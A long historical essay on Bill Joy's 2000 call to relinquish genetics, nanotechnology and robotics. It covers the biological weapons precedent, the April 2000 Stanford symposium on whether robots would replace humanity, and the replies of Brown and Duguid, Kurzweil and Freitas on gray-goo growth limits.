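Joy never listed what he wanted people to give up. He thought golden rice, a crop with genes for vitamin A, was probably a good thing, and he was still working on software, although he could imagine becoming morally obliged to stop. He hoped that people would agree on what they wanted from the future and then see what they should relinquish. Inspectors could not enforce a ban without a clearer account of what it covers.

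Joy was more specific about enforcement. Inspectors would have to check physical facilities and work "in cyberspace". Companies would have to be open about their research, in return for new ways of protecting their intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for it. He cited the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the atomic bomb and later called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom, but thought the verification problem could be solved.

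Joy's own premises make this hard to believe. He wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work gets harder to tell apart from legitimate work, and that GNR does not divide clearly into military and commercial uses. If an attacker needs no rare materials or large facilities, inspectors have little to look for. Whistleblowing requires colleagues who might notice something, but Kaczynski, Joy's own example of a dangerous individual, worked alone in a cabin. Relinquishment could still help by preventing the discoveries such a person would need, but every capable country and company would have to avoid making them, and someone would have to recognise which discoveries were dangerous before anyone had made them. A ban might also let something through, which was Joy's reason for rejecting shields.

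Joy saw the atomic bomb as a warning of what happens when people act too late. The project began out of fear that Hitler would build a bomb first, but it continued after Germany surrendered, which Joy attributed mainly to momentum. In 1946 the United States proposed handing nuclear weapons work to an international agency, a form of relinquishment, but the United Nations never adopted the plan. Joy thought the situation in 1945 was simpler than his own because inspectors could measure radioactivity and tests were easy to detect. He also wanted to cut the world's nuclear arsenals to 100 weapons, which he thought would remove the threat of nuclear extinction and help people form a habit of relinquishment.

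### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's main evidence that relinquishment could work was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he called "a shining example". President Nixon announced it in November 1969, without asking for anything in return. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the destruction of the American stockpiles to 1971–1972. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned such weapons. Drawing on Meselson, Joy explained that the Americans had realised these weapons were difficult to create but much easier to copy, so pioneering them helped other countries to threaten the United States.

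The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. According to Zilinskas, its leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to start this new programme, which would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that five military facilities worked on biological weapons, as did nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. The full scale came out only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention. So in Joy's best example of a relinquished technology, one signatory made a huge secret effort to turn genetic engineering, one of his three dangerous technologies, into a weapon.

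Joy could have known this from Meselson's talk, which he cited for the precedent while leaving out the Soviet violations it covers. Meselson states plainly in the talk that the Soviet Union did not abide by the convention. He describes a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan with ten 20,000-litre fermenters for making anthrax, and the 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk, when escaping anthrax killed nearly 70 people.

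The unconditional renunciation that Joy admired did not convince the Soviets. Former officials of the Soviet programme said they had believed it was a hoax to hide an American one. In August 1972 four Soviet officials visited former weapons buildings that the Americans were converting to cancer research, and their leader complained that the visit had been superficial. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that a false belief that the Americans were still making anthrax weapons may have led the Soviets to expand their own anthrax programme massively, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

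Better inspections might have reduced that suspicion, but some Soviet scientists would still have had something to gain from an arms race, whatever the Americans did. Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the new programme to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party leadership would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

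Nixon's decision may still have been wise. The United States had nuclear weapons and lost little by giving up biological ones, and Meselson's reasoning holds even if other countries cheat. But the decision is a poor model for what Joy wanted. The United States gave up a weapon and kept the underlying science and research on defences, whereas Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge, in fields where companies expected to make large profits. And if a single replicator or plague could wipe out humanity, one country's restraint would not protect anyone from a country that cheated.

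The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also cited, is a better precedent for verification. Meselson reported that in its first two and a half years, about 200 trained inspectors carried out some 350 inspections, including some at storage sites holding about 8 million munitions. Stockpiles of that size are much easier to find than a dangerous idea or a culture of bacteria.

Joy wrote that enforcing relinquishment would take a system "similar to that for biological weapons", but on an unprecedented scale. In 2000 the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, staff or budget, though diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a protocol to add inspections. In November 2001 John Bolton, the head of the American delegation, declared the protocol "dead" (*Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, Issues in Science and Technology). On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general,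 António Guterres, told the convention's members that it still had no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

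## The Stanford symposium of 1 April 2000

On the afternoon of 1 April 2000, shortly after Joy published his essay, he, Kurzweil and Moravec spoke at a free Stanford symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The organiser and chair was Douglas Hofstadter, who taught cognitive science at Indiana University and had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds, mathematics and self-reference.

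### Why Hofstadter called it

According to Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, Hofstadter had been a vocal critic of several major artificial intelligence projects. In 1997 he organised an earlier series at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human creativity, and invited both people who had built the programs and prominent critics. For the session on chess and Go he chose Monroe Newborn, who argued that programs like Deep Blue were thinking, and Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess player who had written critically about computer chess.

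Kurzweil's and Moravec's books then raised a larger question for Hofstadter. In *Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity* (2005), he recalled that a serious reader would have had little reason to notice such wild-sounding claims if their authors had not been so respectable and the reviews so prominent. The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing both books for the *New York Times*, had doubted what they said about consciousness but accepted their technical claims at face value. *Scientific American* had recommended Moravec's book, and President Clinton gave Kurzweil the National Medal of Technology at almost the same time as *Wired* published Joy's "apocalyptic reaction". This attention justified examining the forecasts but gave little reason to believe them, since a philosopher's review, for example, doesn't test estimates of the brain's computing power.

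A first gathering, titled "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", took place at Indiana University on 6 March 1999. In their announcement, the organisers asked whether the books were "the sublimest of hokum" or something to take seriously. Kambouris, Meister and Witmer (1999) passed the announcement on to a mailing list for humanities scholars in *12.0431 millennarian dooms*. Hofstadter gave the introduction. The nine panellists included a sociologist, two psychologists and a professor of English, and more than 300 people came to listen.

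One of the panellists, the information scientist Rob Kling, had organised the event. In the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, the columnist Gary Chapman reported Kling's complaint that the forecasters avoided the economics of their predictions. Kling argued that companies build robots and programs, and mostly want them for specific, limited jobs. He also thought the forecasters' books neglected people's dependence on "dumb" systems, such as the software that might fail at the start of the year 2000. Moravec's plan for a series of products, each paying for the next, partly answered the economic complaint, but Kling was not on the Stanford panel to question him about it.

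In his announcement of the Stanford meeting, Hofstadter said that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books were "not the works of crackpots", though he called their scenarios surrealistic and often shocking. He also said that the two men had come out with the books "independently". They did write them separately, but both were extending the same trend in computing power.

*Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an attendee's account in The Integrity Papers, reports that Hofstadter also had selfish reasons for calling the meeting. He told the audience in his opening remarks that he hoped to find a theory that would make sense of both scientific discovery and human experience. He really wanted to ask "Who will be 'we' in '93?", meaning 2093 or any later century. If machines took over from people, would they be our successors, as grandchildren are, or just something else that had taken our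 place?

He left without an answer and later told the same attendee that he had heard nothing new of the kind he was looking for. In 2000 he thought the forecasts deserved a serious hearing but did not commit himself to them. He later changed this position.

### The panel and the crowd

Hofstadter chose Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland as the four main speakers. Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had invented genetic algorithms, which solve problems by breeding candidate solutions and keeping the best. The other four panellists were Ralph Merkle, the nanotechnology researcher; Kevin Kelly of *Wired*; Frank Drake, a radio astronomer who headed the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations; and John Koza, who had extended Holland's method to breeding whole computer programs.

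Hofstadter admitted at the start that he had stacked the panel, but listeners disagreed about what he meant. Ken Clements, who wrote about the event on the Extropians' list, thought Hofstadter had left out the anti-technology movement, leaving Joy alone on that side. Linksvayer, who was also there, corrected him, saying that Hofstadter had not invited anyone who believes that intelligence requires a biological brain. The Integrity Papers support Linksvayer, since their correspondent understood that the meeting was not for debating whether machines could be conscious.

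The choice excluded people like John Searle, whose argument with Kurzweil in a hotel bar had first made Joy worry. It avoided a potentially endless dispute about whether machines can be conscious. This hardly weakened the discussion of danger, because a machine need not be conscious to do harm, but it weakened the discussion of uploading much more. Kurzweil compared a mind to a pattern in a river, which stays while the water molecules change. Moravec went further, suggesting that consciousness might be an interpretation of a pattern, so that someone who knew what to look for might find it in a rock. Many philosophers would take this strange conclusion as a sign of an earlier mistake in the argument, but nobody had come to Stanford to defend that objection.

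Even Joy, the panel's dissenter, seems to have shared the assumption that minds are physical. Asked about spirituality, he cited the biologist E. O. Wilson's hope of explaining all beliefs in physical terms, and said roughly that the game had changed and religious people "just haven't been told yet". The audience therefore heard plenty of disagreement about when intelligent machines would arrive and what to do about them, but almost none about whether they were possible. The panel also had no biologist or arms-control expert, although Joy's case depended on what a small group could do with a germ and what inspectors could do to stop them.

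A reply from Doug Jones shows that Natasha Vita-More had announced the event on the Extropians' transhumanist mailing list by 19 March. She called it the "Kurzweil/Moravec Symposium", a title that did not mention Joy. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute told her own circle that "Foresight's own Ralph Merkle" would take part, warned that things might get heated and asked people to help keep the tone friendly. The computer pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded her message to his own discussion group in Engelbart (2000), *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The next day Leitl (2000) sent the announcement to the Extropians, another transhumanist list and a nanotechnology study group all at once.

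Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, discussed the symposium with Hofstadter the day before and urged him to address personal identity, a subject More had written about and thought Joy had treated offhandedly. Afterwards the institute planned a web page where the panellists could add rebuttals. None of this shows that transhumanists chose the speakers. Seven Stanford bodies, including the philosophy and computer science departments, sponsored the event. Slashdot's *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, a notice on a popular site for programmers, reached far more people than any of the lists.

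The hall overflowed, and the Integrity Papers put the crowd at 700 to 800. Spike Jones, an Extropian, guessed a couple of thousand, including those who couldn't get in. The lower figure is probably safer, as it comes from someone who sat inside all afternoon. Jones was struck that Extropian ideas had "gone mainstream in just 10 years", as he remembered an early nanotechnology conference in Palo Alto with perhaps a couple of hundred people. The turnout shows only that people were interested, and some of that interest was in Joy, whom listeners surrounded in the hallway for most of an hour afterwards.

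### How soon machines would think

Kurzweil spoke first, about the growth of computing power. Linksvayer found this dull, but he had not expected Kurzweil's claim that something like Moore's law also applies to software. If programs were improving at anywhere near the pace of chips, the common objection that fast hardware alone does not produce intelligence would be much weaker.

Holland thought software had not followed Moore's law at all, and he asked Kurzweil for his reasons. By Linksvayer's account, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Those help programmers write the kinds of program they already understand, but nobody understood how to write an intelligent one. Joy joked that the size of an operating system seemed to follow Moore's law but "its function is fixed". The crowd howled. The joke was funny because many of them had bought faster computers that ran their word processors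 no better. Damien Broderick, whose own book *The Spike* had made similar forecasts, found the line in the Wired News report and passed it on to the Extropians.

Holland mainly objected that researchers understood little about intelligence. He argued that predictions thirty years ahead tend to fail unless a strong theory supports them. He compared machine intelligence with fusion power, which would be enormously useful but had not got very far despite five decades and billions in government spending. The comparison is a good one, because the sun proves that fusion works and the brain proves that intelligence does, but engineers can't learn how to build their own just from knowing that these natural examples exist.

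He also set Go against chess. Chess players have about 35 legal moves in a typical position and Go players about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering

35⁴ ≈ 1.5 million lines of play in chess, and

250⁴ ≈ 3.9 billion in Go,

which is about 2,600 times as many. Making up that difference with hardware alone would take more than eleven doublings, and the gap widens with every further move. Chess programs could also get a rough idea of who was winning by counting pieces, whereas nobody had a comparably simple rule for Go. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion mainly by searching very fast, but in 2000 the best Go programs still lost to decent amateurs. Holland's example showed that success in one game did not carry over to another that looked rather similar, and it gave people a definite achievement to watch for.

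A member of the audience asked whether the computers of the time could run an intelligent program brought back from a hundred years in the future. Kurzweil and Moravec both seemed to think that the machines lacked the storage and the speed. Linksvayer could accept the point about storage but not the one about speed, because an intelligent program should still be intelligent on a slow machine, even if it takes longer to run. McCarthy had raised the same difficulty with Moravec in 1976. The audience member's question remained a good one, because a forecaster who says that hardware is the obstacle should be able to say what the right program would do on existing hardware.

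Moravec gave a more practical talk than his books might suggest. He said Kurzweil had covered most of what he would have said, except that Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain, while Moravec preferred to build useful robots and improve them. His starting point was the Stanford Cart, a robot that in 1979 took about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room while mapping about thirty objects. By 2000, a robot with 1,000 MIPS could build a three-dimensional map with hundreds of thousands of points about once a second.

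Moravec thought that better maps would solve a commercial problem. Companies had tried to sell robotic cleaning machines in the 1980s, but a specialist had to map every room and return whenever the customer wanted a new area cleaned. Paying someone the minimum wage to push a machine was cheaper. A robot that made its own maps would need no specialist, since an ordinary worker could lead it along a route once while it recorded the surroundings. Existing research robots got lost or stuck about once a day, and he estimated that with three-dimensional maps they would run for months between such failures.

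He expected such maps on factory vehicles within five years. He hoped to have a robot vacuum cleaner before 2010 that would explore its new home, work out when nobody was in, and empty itself at a docking station, so that its owner would clear the dustbin only about once a month. Larger machines with arms would follow, which could fetch things and scrub toilets, and then, over thirty or forty years, the four generations of universal robots he had described in print. This forecast answers Kling's question about where the machines would come from better than it answers Holland's. Customers would pay for each improvement, but market demand can't guarantee that engineers will discover how to make a robot reason.

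Moravec was careful about how far robots had come, comparing 1,000 MIPS with the nervous system of a guppy. The Integrity Papers badly misreported this, saying that computers stood at 10 MIPS and needed about 1,000 to match living things. Their correspondent's account is more reliable on the mood in the hall than on the figures.

Koza gave a figure of his own. He had tried many times to breed programs that would imitate a small piece of human perception or intelligence, roughly what a brain does in one second, and each attempt took about 10¹⁵ operations. An ordinary computer running at a realistic 100 million operations a second would need ten million seconds, or nearly four months. If a single "brain second" took that much computation, imitating a whole mind seemed a very distant prospect.

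Koza's figure falls between Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations for a second of brain activity and Kurzweil's of 2 × 10¹⁶, but Koza was estimating the computation needed to find a program, while Moravec and Kurzweil were estimating the computation needed to run a finished one. Kurzweil replied, using his own speech-recognition software as the example, that once a program has learned a skill, anyone can copy it with almost no effort, so humanity would have to run the search only once.

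That reply works only after a search has succeeded, and Koza's small successes did not guarantee that breeding would find anything as complicated as a mind. Even so, Koza's was the weaker of the two sceptical arguments. Computers a million times faster, which Joy expected by 2030, would finish each four-month search in ten seconds. They would not answer Holland's objection, because faster machines alone don't supply a theory. Koza's figure is also uncertain, because it comes from Linksvayer, who admitted that he was fuzzy on the details. The Integrity Papers, whose correspondent thought Koza the most important person there, do not mention the figure.

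### Kelly's "no way"

Kelly was the only speaker who set out to answer the question in the title, and he went through it word by word. His talk survives in a transcript, Kelly (2000), *Spiritual Robots*, while the record of Koza's argument depends on a listener's memory. Kelly said that civilisation had lasted about 400 generations of 25 years each, and that 2100 was only four generations away. He expected people to spend those four generations in "a 100-year identity crisis", asking what humans were and what they were good for.

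Kelly based his argument against replacement on biology. A new species rarely takes the place of an old one and usually fits in among the existing species, which is why there are now about two million of them. Most extinctions, in his view, had other causes, such as comets. He expected minds to multiply in the same way, with engineers making millions of different kinds, each suited to its own niche. He held up a pocket calculator and said it was better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, yet nobody felt threatened by it because it was so unlike a person. The audience applauded when he said there was "no way" such minds would replace humanity by 2100.

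Moravec had drawn the opposite lesson from biology with his marsupials, and biology has examples of both. Rats and cats that sailors brought to islands have wiped out many native birds. More seriously, Kelly had not shown that people would keep a niche of their own. He said in the same talk that technology would aim to do every single thing humans do, "not as a single species, but as a million different species". A worker who loses one job to one machine and the next job to another is no better off than a worker who loses both to the same machine. Kelly thought people would then be free to do whatever they liked, which assumes that someone would still support them. His argument is a reason to doubt that a single race of robots will take over, but a much weaker reason to doubt the squeeze that Moravec had described.

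Kelly treated loss of control as normal. Parents raise children knowing they will have to let them go, and he thought people should train machines to be good citizens and then do the same. He proposed that the power of a technology is proportional to how far it is out of control, a claim Joy could have used in his own essay. In a later written version, The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Kelly explained that the training meant giving robots values so that they could make responsible decisions once released. This was closer to the problem of designing a machine's goals than anything Joy had proposed, but Kelly did not say how to give robots values. The comparison with children is also limited, because children are born with much of human nature, while Kelly himself said these minds would be more like aliens.

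He compared meeting such minds with making contact with extraterrestrials. Drake then described the progress of radio searches for them, which he thought still had to improve about a thousandfold before they could monitor the whole sky over a broad range of frequencies. His talk had little to do with how soon machines would think or whether anybody should stop them.

### Whether to stop

The participants divided differently over relinquishment than over timing. Linksvayer counted Joy in favor of relinquishment, with some support from Koza, and Merkle and Moravec against it, with support from Kurzweil. Koza doubted that intelligent machines were near but had some sympathy for giving up dangerous research. These views are compatible because engineered diseases could appear before intelligent machines do.

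Disease seems to have been Joy's main subject. Linksvayer heard him argue that disturbed people would soon be able to make extremely virulent germs in their basements, and that a handful of them could doom everybody. Joy dwelt on the plagues of ancient Greece and the Middle Ages, when armies catapulted infected bodies over city walls. His essay had given engineered plagues only a few sentences. The Integrity Papers report that he talked more about machines with no values to guide them and a slime of tiny self-copying robots. Neither witness is neutral, since Linksvayer found Joy annoying and the other writer admired him, but Moravec's reply at the symposium supports Linksvayer's account because it addressed terrorism by individuals and engineered disease.

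Linksvayer believed Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent, a higher estimate than in his essay, which had cited Leslie's figure of at least 30 percent. Joy still said little about what relinquishment would involve. He pointed again to arms-control treaties and their inspections, and mentioned strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Strict liability might well make a drug company more cautious, but it would not deter someone working alone with nothing to lose, and it could not compensate anyone after an extinction.

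Spike Jones remained opposed to what he called neo-Luddism, but he thought Joy had made a better case on stage than in *Wired*, and had done so before "a hostile audience". He also thought that the arguments about danger needed an answer.

Moravec tried to give one. Dynamite is everywhere, he said, and in a sense it reproduces itself, because anybody can learn the recipe from a book. Societies have suffered isolated attacks and developed ways to limit them, much as living things developed immune systems after other organisms began to eat them. He added that nature already produces terrible diseases, and medicine handles them far better than it did during the plagues. If someone released an engineered disease, there might be "considerable damage", but the world would mobilise a thousand times as many people against it as had created it.

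Joy had already identified the weak point in the comparison with dynamite when he wrote that a bomb blows up only once. Only the recipe for dynamite spreads, whereas an outbreak whose cases double every five days grows a thousandfold in fifty days. A thousandfold advantage in manpower therefore helps only if the defenders start work in time. The example of immune systems is not very reassuring either, since they evolved over countless generations in which the creatures without good defences died. Moravec also thought people could escape the threat by ceasing to be biological. By his own timetable that was decades away, and although he was less sure than Joy that engineered diseases would be easy to make, he gave no reason to think people could make this change before someone made such a disease.

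His better argument used Joy's premises against him. If the new technologies need no special materials and work on a small scale, and if each small improvement lets one company grow at another's expense, then the chance of stopping them is "essentially zero". Joy's essay had not solved this problem.

Merkle sat next to Joy for most of the day, and the two clashed several times. According to the Integrity Papers, Merkle argued that researchers had to get to nanotechnology first, because otherwise someone with a less pleasant view of the world might. He promised a machine in every home that could make almost anything its owner wanted. To prevent runaway copying, he relied on what he called the broadcast architecture, in which a nanomachine receives its instructions from outside instead of carrying a complete set, as a cell does in its DNA. If the broadcast stops, the machine can't go on copying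 itself.

When Merkle asked who had heard of the idea, almost nobody raised a hand, and Linksvayer suspected that many people were imagining some kind of computer network, as he had been. He was not convinced by the idea, because storing instructions inside a nanomachine should take few resources, and a machine that accepts instructions from outside might accept bad ones from an intruder. He thought it would be simpler and safer to build machines that do one task a fixed number of times and then stop working. Either design would reduce the risk of an accident, but somebody who wanted to build a weapon could leave the safeguard out.

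Joy then asked whether nanotechnology was "mainly offensive or defensive". The Integrity Papers report that Merkle fudged his answer while the audience got excited, mostly on his side. The question was important because Merkle's argument for developing nanotechnology first depends on the answer. A responsible country that did so could protect itself, and perhaps everyone else, if defence had the advantage. But if attack had the advantage, that country would gain a weapon and be safe only for the short time before the knowledge spread. According to Linksvayer, who largely agreed with Merkle, he answered mostly with wisecracks at Stanford. Linksvayer thought he had not even tried to address Joy's points. Merkle later replied to Joy at greater length in writing.

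Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on hardware and software because of the harm it might do. Everyone laughed except Joy. The joke was pointed because Joy had written that he could imagine a duty to stop but was still working. Half an hour later Kurzweil paid tribute to him and granted that pressing ahead at full speed with every kind of research was probably naive, though he didn't name any research that he would hold back. Only the Integrity Papers record this, and their correspondent was glad to hear it, but it is consistent with the strict controls that Kurzweil had already imagined in his book.

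## Replies, guidelines and law, 2000–2005

Joy's essay got attention largely because of who had written it and where it appeared. The *New York Times* had presented him as a dissenter from his own industry. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, pointed out that *Wired* was an equally unlikely place for such a warning, since it had enthusiastically promoted the digital age for most of a decade. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that Joy's warnings were "not entirely new". He thought people were listening because Joy was a leading technologist, much as they had listened when the currency speculator George Soros made vague criticisms of capitalism. Kurzweil himself had published many of the same warnings more than a year before Joy.

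Some who replied thought Joy was wrong about the technology, or about how society would respond to it. Kurzweil and the nanotechnologists mostly accepted the dangers but objected to relinquishment.

### Whether society would hold the technology back

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied society and education at Berkeley, published their reply to Joy in *The Industry Standard* on 13 April 2000. They thought Joy saw the technology clearly but left people out of his account. Their main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected reactors to become so small and cheap that every house would have one, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. Neither side foresaw the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl that greatly slowed the industry. Genetic engineering seemed to be going the same way.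 It had looked unstoppable a year earlier, but since then Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds and consumers had begun to boycott modified foods.

These examples show that the public can stop a product, but they are less relevant to a weapon. A power company needs customers, a licence and a site that neighbours can picket, and the lone attacker Joy feared needs none of these. Public opposition slowed nuclear power stations but did not stop several countries from building bombs. The argument works better against Joy's claim that companies would carry the dangerous technologies forward for profit, since companies need customers.

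Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They said Joy had gone from genetic engineering to a "white plague", and from simulations to runaway nanomachines, as if little lay in between. They knew the simulations well, because Drexler and Merkle had worked with them at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. They thought this work had shown that molecular machines were possible in theory, but that nobody had described in any detail how to get from a simulation to a working device.

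They also thought worries about robots were premature, because the robots of 2000 could not learn in any significant way and computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They added that robots would not threaten society until they could do things like join a union, pass a law or survive a committee meeting. But a machine could take people's jobs or help somebody design a virus without having these social abilities.

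Kurzweil thought that sceptics made the opposite mistake of assuming that progress would continue at its current pace. By his reckoning the pace doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the present rate. The sum works if the first decade already runs at twice the present rate:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Half of this total comes from the last decade, so the total depends heavily on the doubling never slowing down. The underlying disagreement was over whether the remaining steps would get harder faster than the tools improved, and neither side could measure how hard the steps were.

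Brown and Duguid ended by thanking Joy. They believed that Malthus, who predicted that society would starve itself, and H. G. Wells, who predicted that technology would crush it, had both helped to prevent those outcomes by warning people. They thought Joy might do the same, though like the others he had said too little about how to respond. If they were right, society's ability to adapt is no reason to ignore warnings, because it depends partly on people taking them seriously.

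### How much to give up

Kurzweil disliked being cast as the optimist to Joy's pessimist. He said he shared Joy's concerns and had helped bring them to Joy's attention. In public discussions, he said, he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible. He expected that college laboratories would soon be able to make designer diseases. He thought self-copying nanomachines were at least one decade away, and probably more than two, and that robots more intelligent than people would come after that.

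He objected to giving up whole fields because cancer patients would lose treatments and any country that stopped would be committing "economic suicide". He also argued that nobody could ban nanotechnology, because it was the result of a general trend towards smaller devices rather than a single project. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil later said that, by his models, devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, which would make most technology nanotechnology by the 2020s.

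The trend toward smaller technology does make it unworkable to ban everything small. But Joy was worried about machines that copy themselves, and chip makers can shrink transistors without building such machines.

Kurzweil supported his case with a passage by Kaczynski, whom he introduced only as an "observer". It argued that people can't keep the good parts of technology and get rid of the bad, because advanced medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computer science. Kurzweil had introduced Kaczynski the same way in the book that first disturbed Joy. This time the passage conflicted with his own position, since he went on to name some bad parts that he thought people could get rid of.

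He also warned that a broad ban would drive research underground, where terrorists "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". This is partly right, because researchers who obeyed a ban might no longer know enough to build defences, and a state could carry on in secret, as the Soviet Union had with biological weapons. But small groups would find the work much harder without suppliers, journals or colleagues, so a ban could still delay them.

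Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would rule out particular designs and leave the rest of a field alone. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and suggested banning self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. He also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. He pointed out that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out particular words in telephone calls. Joy, too, had expected people to lose some privacy.

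Kurzweil offered computer viruses as an encouraging test case. These programs copy themselves, and people had once feared that they would destroy computer networks, but defences had kept the damage to well under a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computing. He thought people would respond far more intensely to something lethal. The comparison leaves out how easily computers recover. An engineer can wipe an infected machine, restore its files from a copy, and send the same repair to millions of machines in a day. The average damage from past viruses is also a poor guide to the worst case, which was what worried Joy.

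By Kurzweil's account, he and Joy had argued in public and in private. They agreed that technology should progress and that people should worry about its dark side, and disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment. It is hard to tell how far apart they were, because Joy had never listed what he wanted people to give up.

### How fast gray goo could spread

Joy had repeated Drexler's warning that runaway nanomachines could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, checked this claim in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), citing Joy's essay among the discussions that had prompted him to do so. "Ecophagy" is his word for eating the ecosystem.

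He began with a machine that nothing slows down. The smallest one that could live off natural materials would have about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and it might copy itself in 100 seconds. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23 percent is carbon. Machines made mostly of carbon could therefore reach a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, some 7 × 10³² times the weight of the first one. Freitas assumed that each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, so that the total grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every 100 seconds:

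ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 76

76 × 100 seconds = 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

A shortage of sulphur could make the machines copy themselves up to 41 times more slowly, because existing designs needed more of it than living things contain. The machines would also need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, drifting on the wind at ten metres a second. But an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes, so distance protects much better against a laboratory accident than against a deliberate attack.

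The limit that Freitas stressed most was heat. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of such machinery would give off about 100 megajoules, and if too many machines worked at once they would cook their own food. In Freitas's simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the Earth absorbs 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and settles at 281 kelvins, or 8 °C. A warmer planet gives off more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature *T*:

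power given off = 2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ watts.

At 285 kelvins, four degrees warmer, it gives off about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts. The machines could therefore add the difference, about 10¹⁶ watts, without warming the Earth by more than four degrees. Freitas took the heat from converting the biosphere as

5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 100 megajoules per kg = 5 × 10²³ joules

5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months.

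He chose four degrees because he thought climate monitoring would immediately detect a change of that size. Faster machines would be easier to spot. Machines that warmed the Earth by 19 degrees could finish in about seven months, and heat would begin to slow them when they made up only 0.001 percent of the biomass, with 17 doublings still to go.

The 20 months looks too long even on Freitas's own figures. Drexler's 100 megajoules is for each kilogram of finished machine, but Freitas applied it to the whole biomass, although he estimated that less than a quarter of it could become machines. Applying it only to that part, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, gives less than five months.

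Freitas also considered "gray dust", tiny machines that would float in the air, run on sunlight and build themselves from atmospheric gases. They could block out the sun in two days, and existing instruments would detect the dimming three and a half hours before the blackout was complete. As a defence, he designed a net of microscopic fibres carried by small robots that could not copy themselves. Launching 88 kilograms of these robots from each of a million sites would sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. That is much longer than the warning time, so the sky might still go dark for a while, though Freitas pointed out that the dust would multiply more slowly once it had blocked its own sunlight.

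Joy had feared that an accident could release gray goo, but Freitas thought that a machine able to eat every kind of living thing would need such careful design that it was very unlikely to arise by accident. Freitas found deliberate attacks harder to dismiss. An attacker's machines could multiply quietly and then all turn to destruction at once. Defenders would have several advantages while the machines were multiplying, but after that only preparations they had already made would help. Freitas imagined 10²¹ monitoring robots that would catch an infestation early by visiting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year.

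### What the Extropians made of it

In a notice called *Thinking about nanotech accidents*, the Foresight Institute asked people coming to its next gathering to read Freitas's paper first. The paper got a rougher reception on the Extropians' list. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed hard numbers in a debate that had mostly lacked them, but did not accept the conclusion. The 20 months made sense only if the machines were trying to escape notice, which he thought absurd for something that was consuming the world. He also objected to the figure of 100 megajoules. By Freitas's own figures, plants need only 38, so the paper assumed that advanced nanotechnology would be less efficient than plants. At 10 megajoules, the seven-month scenario would take about three weeks.

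Freitas had justified his figure by saying that early machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than living cells. Finney pointed out that the attackers would then be using early nanotechnology, while the defenders' robots would be among the most sophisticated imaginable. By the time anyone could build robots to inspect every cell on the planet, gray goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over". He suspected that Foresight had made a political decision to play down the danger.

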